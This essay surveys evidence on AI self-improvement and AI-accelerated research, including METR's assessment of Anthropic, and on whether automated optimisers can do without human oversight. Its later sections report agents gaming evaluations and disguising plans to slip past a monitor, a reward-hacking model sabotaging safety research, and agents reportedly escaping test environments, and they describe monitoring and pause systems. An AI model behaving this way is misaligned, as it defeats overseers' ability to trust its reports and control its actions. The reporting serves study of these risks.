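Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights, not from the previous session's edited weights. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three, with each submission replacing the one before. Three independent edits would be in rising order of accuracy by chance one time in six. No edited model acted as the editor in a later session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edits made the model better at editing. The model's success at changing its weights is still surprising, because a learning rule normally makes those changes.

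### The cost of checking each improvement

Most of these systems have to test every new version on many tasks to find out whether it is better. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that does not need these tests. In each round, the agent looks for limitations in its own code and writes several separate fixes, all starting from the same version. It then reads the results and combines the compatible fixes into one new agent. The only automatic checks are whether the code runs and whether its basic functions work.

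On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, ELITE's agent improved from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% on the same tasks, a difference of less than one task, but took 8.8 times as long. A related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3% and took 3.2 times as long as ELITE. It picks parent agents by how well their descendants perform, which comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve than picking them by their own scores.

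ELITE's performance collapsed when the researchers removed the automatic checks, which fits the finding by Pu and colleagues that self-play needs a filter to keep out broken programs. A capable language model can apparently judge many changes to code by reading them. But the scores measure how well the agents solve programming tasks, not whether later agents combined fixes better than the first one did.

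Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured how many tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, self-improvement uses. They tested three elaborate methods, Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, on a sequence of 105 software tasks and another of 89 command-line tasks. Two language models attempted each sequence. Checking old and new versions took 75% to 94% of the tokens these methods used for improvement.

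The researchers compared the three methods with a simple one, in which the agent revises a short note about its failures after every four tasks and never tests the revision. The note-taking agent was at least as accurate as all three methods in every setting and used about two thirds fewer tokens on average. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than an agent that never changed, and used 3.6% more tokens.

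An improvement that takes many tokens to develop can still save tokens overall if the agent uses it for long enough. On the command-line tasks with one of the models, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, and its agents then used about 30 million fewer than the note-taker to do the tasks. If that saving continued with no further improvement, it would offset the 578 million tokens after about 1,700 tasks. That might be worthwhile for a company that runs millions of tasks, but Meta-Harness was also slightly less accurate, at 77.5% compared with 78.7%.

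Zhang, Li and Wang's results show that comparison with an unchanging agent is too easy a test. An elaborate system for self-improvement should also outperform an agent that uses a page of notes. Their study did not test the Darwin Gödel Machine, AIDE² or ELITE, so it doesn't show that those systems waste tokens.

### Whether these systems accelerate

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026 preprint; separate from the survey by Chen and colleagues) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing more of them. It finds no evidence yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

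The hyperagents' gain in mathematics grading supports the first part of this conclusion. The best evidence against the second part is the new editor's faster progress in the ignition test, but that test was inconclusive.

A possible explanation is that too much of each system stays fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision can keep accelerating only if the set of changes an agent can reach grows, and that it levels off if the set stays the same. The paper suggests that an agent could enlarge this set by rewriting its tools and instructions while the language model stays frozen, and proposes to test this by varying only those parts. If so, a loop with a frozen model is not necessarily about to run out of improvements. The hyperagents' memory and score tracking may be early examples of such additions, although their advantage had mostly disappeared after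 200 rounds.

The tests so far may also have been too small. Detecting a difference half as large usually takes four times as many runs, which for the ignition test would mean 24 runs instead of six. Each would last about four days at the pace of the original eight-day run, and the AIDE² researchers considered a decisive version of the test too expensive.

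## Whether AI-assisted research is speeding up AI progress

A decisive ignition test may cost too much for a small research team, but AI companies already use each model to help build the next. If that help matters, their models should be improving faster than they used to. The most detailed evidence so far on whether they are comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, covers only Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

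### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

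On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

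Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

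METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain the full report, which is about 100 pages long.

### How the index works

Anthropic's index is its own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts many benchmarks on a single scale. An average of test scores would not work well for this, because older tests become too easy and newer ones were too hard for older models. Epoch's approach instead estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, so that the expected score is

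score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

If a is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on a test with a difficulty of 140, 50% on one at 150, and 27% on one at 160. A later model that scores 73% on the middle test and 50% on the hardest gets an ability of 160. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together can put two models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

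The weak point is the difference in difficulty between tests. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 50% on an easy, a medium and a hard test respectively. If the medium test is 10 points harder than the easy one and the hard test is 20 points harder than the medium one, progress has doubled in speed. If the hard test is only 11 points harder than the medium one, progress has barely accelerated, even though the scores are the same. Ord raised this problem of choosing a scale with chess ratings.

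METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each AI model's score. Epoch now estimates that error with a statistical model introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), but a better estimate of the error doesn't establish which assumption about difficulty is right.

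The index also leaves out work that is hard to grade. A model can score points for fixing a bug when a test can confirm the fix, but not for noticing that a research project is pointless. METR gives this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. The omission could also hide progress. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

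### Whether progress has really accelerated

The measured acceleration also depends on the starting period. If Anthropic's models gained 10 index points a year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after, progress sped up by a factor of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 12 points, the factor is about 1.6. METR considers it possible that the earlier period was unusually slow. When it included models from all developers, it found a factor of only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

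Ord has offered another explanation. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic completed in early 2026, came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. In the example, if 5 of the 19 points came from that jump, the remaining 14 would be 1.4 times the old rate, which is also Ord's estimate from the real data.

The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could be read as showing a jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but the newer models continue along the steeper line. Their scores are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document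 Anthropic published with that model. But three models trained within a few months cover only a short stretch of the new trend.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the index was the main part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Its judgement deserves some weight because its staff saw both the public and the private evidence, but it can't settle the dispute for people who haven't seen both. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but I don't think it can distinguish 1.4 from 2.

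### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. If compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, for example, it would have contributed to progress in both periods but couldn't explain why progress was faster in the second.

The rest of the process must therefore have sped up by more than the total. Suppose the old pace was 1, and growing computing power contributed 0.5 of it and still contributes the same amount. At a total pace of 1.9, better methods and data would have to contribute the other 1.4, almost three times the 0.5 they contributed before.

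Those improvements could have come from people, since a new method can speed up progress without AI doing the research. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, had already done so. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. The first of these models appeared in 2024, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration that began in October 2025.

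METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. One researcher called hiring the biggest factor. METR's case for AI as the main cause by October 2026 rests partly on timing, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A hiring spree or a single discovery might have started the acceleration, but would explain less well why it lasted. Researchers also said they now have Claude program experiments that they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code.

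Staff gave more dramatic estimates. In informal polls on the workplace chat program Slack, users of the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and a person who programs 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

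People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows how wrong such impressions can be. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

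A count of finished work avoids this problem but has others. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, given this increase, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. In one common model, if coding and everything else matter equally, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding counts for only a third, output doubles.

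This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. The real gain is smaller if AI writes longer programs for the same job, or if people merge code for experiments they previously wouldn't have thought worth running. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### What the 80% means

METR's attribution applies to the increase in speed over the old rate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that, it added 0.72, and the speed without it would have been 1.18. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The table shows how this result changes with the estimates.

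| Speed compared with the old rate | AI's share of the increase | Speed without AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.14 |

Even the main estimate is approximate, because it combines figures from two different periods. The 1.9 covers the whole year after October 2025, while the 80% is METR's guess about the acceleration in October 2026, after AI's role had grown. The old rate also includes whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the table measures only the additional help.

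The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's researchers disagree on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If Ord is right about the total and METR is right about the share, AI sped up progress by about 30%, which is a measurable effect on the development of new models but much smaller than the headline figure.

### Anthropic's own measurements

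Anthropic had already published an index of AI-led research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). For the index, the company divides its research into tasks and rates how far Claude automates each one, on a scale that Epoch AI developed.

In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from almost none earlier in the year. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. Anthropic said that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the work it measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so outsiders would need to rate a sample before relying on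 the exact numbers.

The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. The gain would be smaller because people still supervise those tasks. Most of an AI speed-up of 1.6 would therefore have to come from work that people lead and Claude assists with. This fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant.

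The index may be more useful as a trend. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the early tasks may have been the easiest to automate. If the remaining tasks depend on deciding which experiments are worth running, a trend based on about a year of ratings could be a poor predictor of when Claude will be able to do them.

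Anthropic has also set a threshold of two years of progress in one. If AI speeds up its research that much, the company plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place. Its published estimates rose quickly towards this level. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave at least 1.5, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. These numbers don't independently confirm METR's 1.9, because they come largely from the same index with different models included.

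The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. Brinsa quotes its statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to an Associated Press article on the news site KSL.

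METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since said it has crossed this threshold. The statement, made in a filing for its stock-market listing, is partly a forecast, because it rests on both the current pace and what the company expects from its next models. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise fast progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "closing the loop" of AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan in the October version of the filing. But Anthropic also has reasons not to overstate its progress, since a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors, and crossing the threshold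 commits Anthropic to expensive precautions.

McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish an analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands in relation to its policy. The analysis could be quite informative if Anthropic explains how much of the acceleration it attributes to AI, and why.

### Why a faster pace may not last

A doubling of speed doesn't show that progress sustains itself. Even if AI made research permanently more productive, the acceleration could fade because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

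Suppose software quality doubles whenever cumulative research doubles (an r of 1), and a laboratory's growing staff doubles its cumulative research every year. Software quality then doubles once a year. The middle column of the table shows what happens if AI permanently doubles the productivity of everyone at the laboratory but gets no more helpful after that. The last column shows how helpful AI would have to be each year to keep software quality doubling twice a year.

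| Year | Software doublings if AI always doubles productivity | Productivity multiple needed for two doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 12 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 24 |

In the first year, the laboratory does 2 units of new research instead of 1, so its total rises from 1 to 3 instead of 2. By the fourth year, the extra research from earlier years has made the total so large that doubling productivity hardly raises the pace. AI has to become twice as helpful every year to keep the faster pace.

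If Anthropic's progress stays at twice the old rate for several years, that would be evidence that AI's help keeps growing. The progress still wouldn't be self-sustaining, because the staff in this example grows every year. With a fixed staff, AI's help would have to quadruple each year, from 3 to 12 to 48, to maintain that rate. Anthropic's computing power has also kept growing, and METR's comparison doesn't show how fast progress would be if that growth stopped.

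METR looked for things that could stop the acceleration. It found no major bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, whether in ideas for better algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data. This bears on the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments would hold AI researchers back. But METR's view changed several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Finding no bottleneck for the next year also isn't evidence that there will be none when AI does most of the research.

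People still direct AI research and do the most important parts of it, and the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI is weak. As METR understands it, AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the central parts of model training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change.

Some forecasters expect this stage to be short. Mowshowitz reports that the AI Futures Project considers METR's estimate of the AI-driven speed-up to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario the project wrote. All its forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put the most likely date around 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI risks, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and says he was seriously wrong.

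These changes of mind show that METR's result surprised well-informed people, including some who already expected fast progress. The new forecasts add little independent evidence, because METR's report was the biggest reason for them. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the forecasters may have to reverse much of the change.

### Sceptical evidence from before METR's report

Several studies published before METR's findings gave reasons to doubt that AI was driving its own progress, and some held up better than others.

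Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that research productivity rises about 9% per point on the Epoch index, less than the 15% needed for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. If each point takes 15% more research than the last, and research becomes only 9% more productive, each point takes about 5.5% longer. After ten points, the next one would take 1.7 times as long as the first. METR's results don't contradict this, because Anthropic kept adding chips and staff, which can speed up a laboratory even if its software loop would slow down on its own.

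The 9% figure may already be too low. It comes from engineers' own reports, and by the same kind of measure, Anthropic's staff reported twice the gain with the newest model that they had reported with Mythos 5. Productivity doubles in about eight points at 9% per point, and in about five at the 15% needed for acceleration. If the newest model were fewer than five points ahead of Mythos 5, that condition would be met. But this calculation relies on polls that METR considered very weak, so it justifies repeating the estimate with better data, not reversing it.

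Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated in September 2026 that the loop from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to cause an intelligence explosion. If the loop were twice as strong as he thought, it would still need to be 2.5 to 5 times stronger. METR's evidence weakens the claim that AI has little effect on research, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate, because METR measured how fast the models improved, not how much each improvement speeds up the next.

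In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace researchers. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

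This result is compatible with METR's. An agent that can run an experiment in an afternoon can speed up a researcher who knows which experiment to run, even if the agent would choose badly on its own. But two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since July. The study is better evidence that agents lacked scientific judgement at the time than it is of how long they will lack it.

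### What later measurements could show

The next year of index scores could rule out some explanations. In the earlier example, the models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 in the year after. In the following year, they should gain about 10 points if the increase was a one-time jump, about 19 if the higher speed lasts, and 36 if the pace rises by the same proportion each year. In that last case, they should gain 69 the year after.

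A few months of data probably wouldn't be enough, because the difference would be small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. METR or Anthropic would also have to choose the tests and the scale in advance, since choosing them afterwards could put the result anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9. The comparison should use the date a model became available inside the company, as METR's did, because a model can help with research months before its public release.

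Even a gain of 36 points wouldn't by itself show that the loop sustains its own progress. We would also need to know how fast staff, chips and spending on experiments had grown. A period in which a laboratory kept all three constant would be the most informative, but competing companies have little reason to do this.

A more practical experiment would extend the ignition test to real researchers. A laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams with an older model and teams with a newer one, give every team the same time and computing power, measure how much each improved a training method, and repeat this with every new generation of models. Suppose research with the first generation goes 1.6 times as fast as without AI. The feedback is fading if the next two generations raise this to 1.7 and 1.75, and growing if they raise it to 2.4 and 3.6. If it is growing, the remaining question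 is whether it grows faster than the research gets harder.

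## Whether a self-running optimiser can do without human oversight

Even a loop that sustained its own progress would only be raising its scores on the measures people had given it. For example, if a company trained an AI agent to handle customer complaints and rewarded it for each complaint it closed, the loop would only increase the number of complaints closed.

1. The score rises without people. The agent closes more complaints every week, and nobody corrects its replies.
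2. The system pursues what people wanted without people. The agent solves customers' problems and would continue to do so if nobody checked.
3. People can no longer follow what the system does. The agent works so fast, and in such complicated ways, that staff can't tell why it closed a complaint.

A rising score doesn't show that the agent is solving people's problems, because it could also raise the score by closing complaints unread. If staff can't follow its decisions, they lose one way to tell which it is doing. An agent that solved every complaint and one that cheated could be equally hard to follow, so this difficulty is a reason for concern, though people sometimes take it as a sign that a system has outgrown supervision.

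### Where human guidance gets in the way

The case for leaving people out is strongest where the objective is exact. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers made early gains by building their own understanding of a problem into a program, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook the hand-built ones.

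The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero took less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games. A person correcting such a program move by move would probably have held it back.

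However, Sutton's argument is about how to reach a goal, and oversight is also about whether the goal is right. For example, a programmer who wants working software may give an agent 20 tests to pass. The software can pass all of them but fail on a case nobody thought to test, because the tests, though exact, are only a sample of what the programmer wants.

### Oversight by other AI systems

AI can also do some of the overseeing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents correct faults in other models and used separate tests to judge the results. Not every automatic check is good enough, though, since a model that trains on its own majority votes can end up with all its votes agreeing on a wrong answer.

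They chose ten alignment failures (ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want). These included deception, reward hacking, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each failure, they picked a small language model that showed it and ran the following process.

1. Four agents survey earlier research on the failure.
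2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, then chooses a training method and describes it in a short paper before testing it.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It blocks any method that uses test data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
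5. A separate evaluator scores the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tries again. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes. If a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% after, training closed half the gap. The evaluator combines the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero. The evaluator also rejects a method that clearly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

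For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every case, they also reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke it.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and gave each up to eight hours. On the seven failures these people worked on, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to find a method better than the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. In a separate set of 30 runs, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

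In a test closer to what a company would need, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. After about 60 hours of work and around 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on alignment. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

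These results are good evidence that AI can take over much of the labour of correcting known faults. People still decided which ten behaviours counted as faults and how to measure them. Those choices mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the corrections would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know.

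The agents also sometimes cheated. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods and excluded those 39. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the excluded methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure.

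An agent can raise its best score by resubmitting the same model, because every score contains some random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, even though the model has not improved.

### How a rising score can hide a decline

The same thing can happen without any intention to cheat, whenever a system selects strongly by an imperfect measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers were then training language models with reward models, networks that learn to imitate human ratings. Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores and checked how the large model rated those answers.

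The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the kept answers differ more and more from what the model would usually write. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is ln n − (n − 1)/n for this method. With d as its square root, the true reward followed

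R = d(a − b·d)

Here a describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and b describes how quickly errors in the measure offset that improvement. R is the change from the starting model, so zero means no improvement. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| d | True reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The true reward peaks at a/(2b) = 5 and falls back to zero at a/b = 10, while the measured score keeps rising. Someone who watched only that score would see steady progress even after the answers had become worse than the untouched model's.

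These round numbers make the arithmetic easy, but best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers per question to reach d = 5. If b is 0.25, the true reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Generating 1,000 answers, nearly seven times as many, lowers the true reward to 0.95.

The decline happens because a high score can mean either that an answer is good or that the reward model overrates it. Suppose the reward model slightly overrates long answers. The highest-scoring of five answers is probably a good one that may be a little long, but the highest-scoring of a million is more likely to be an extremely long one.

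Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with reinforcement learning, with a slightly different formula. Larger reward models and more rating data reduced the problem. If the measure is exact, as it is in Go, b is zero and further optimisation keeps helping. We can learn little about current systems from the values of a and b, because the language models were small by today's standards and a network supplied the ratings in place of people. The more lasting result is that the measured score can't show when the peak has passed, so someone needs a second source of information about what people wanted.

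### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also do damage outside the task where it starts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat ended the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

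Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A check limited to conversations would have missed this.

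One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop. Without that instruction, the model may have learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that does harmful things. The experiment shows that a flaw in one objective can affect behaviour outside that objective, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where they could work.

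DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that in 2026 agents from several companies escaped their test environments and attacked outside computer systems without being instructed to.

### Errors that neither people nor machines notice

Automated overseers might catch such behaviour if they make different mistakes from the systems they watch. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. In the study of automated researchers, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 2.4% of methods, which may therefore be an underestimate.

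*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes three ways a plan to automate alignment research could fail. The AI might sabotage the research. It might find no solution, in which case people would at least know they had none. Or the research might look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents detect, so that people trust an unsafe successor. The paper focuses on this last case, which could happen even if the AI had no bad intentions.

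They argue that important parts of alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to supervise. Counting the jailbreaks a model resists is much easier than grading an argument that a new kind of model has no hidden goals. The success on the ten known failures is consistent with this, since Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose those failures partly because benchmarks could measure them. This suggests that automated oversight will be most dependable for problems that people already understand well.

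People's ability to catch the remaining errors depends on what they can read. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. One of the automated researchers, for example, called resubmitting its model "just a lottery". Without that comment, a monitor might have mistaken the resubmission for a legitimate check.

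Models' reasoning appears to be getting harder to read. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in early September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three safety researchers had warned inside OpenAI about new model designs that could speed up progress but make systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI later fired the three researchers. It says they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree with the researchers that monitorability is important.

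If reasoning becomes less readable, the number of detected problems could fall while the number of actual problems stays the same or rises. A company that saw only the fall in detected problems might conclude that it could safely reduce oversight.

### What developers want people to keep deciding

OpenAI already automates nearly all of its monitoring, but people still make the most important decision, which is whether to pause a model's activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers inspect a model's activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system then sends likely violations of critical security limits to teams of people. OpenAI expects the team to pause the activity unless it can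 establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stronger rule for starting and continuing training, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

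Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, reports that someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long, training stops automatically. Agents also find and repair training tasks that a model could cheat on.

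Of the six human inputs, these rules mainly cover the decision about when to stop. They also reverse the usual default, since a run stops unless someone approves its continuation. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, so it is too early to know how often anyone will use the veto. In November, OpenAI said that it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends heavily on isolating the model and restricting what it can do. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

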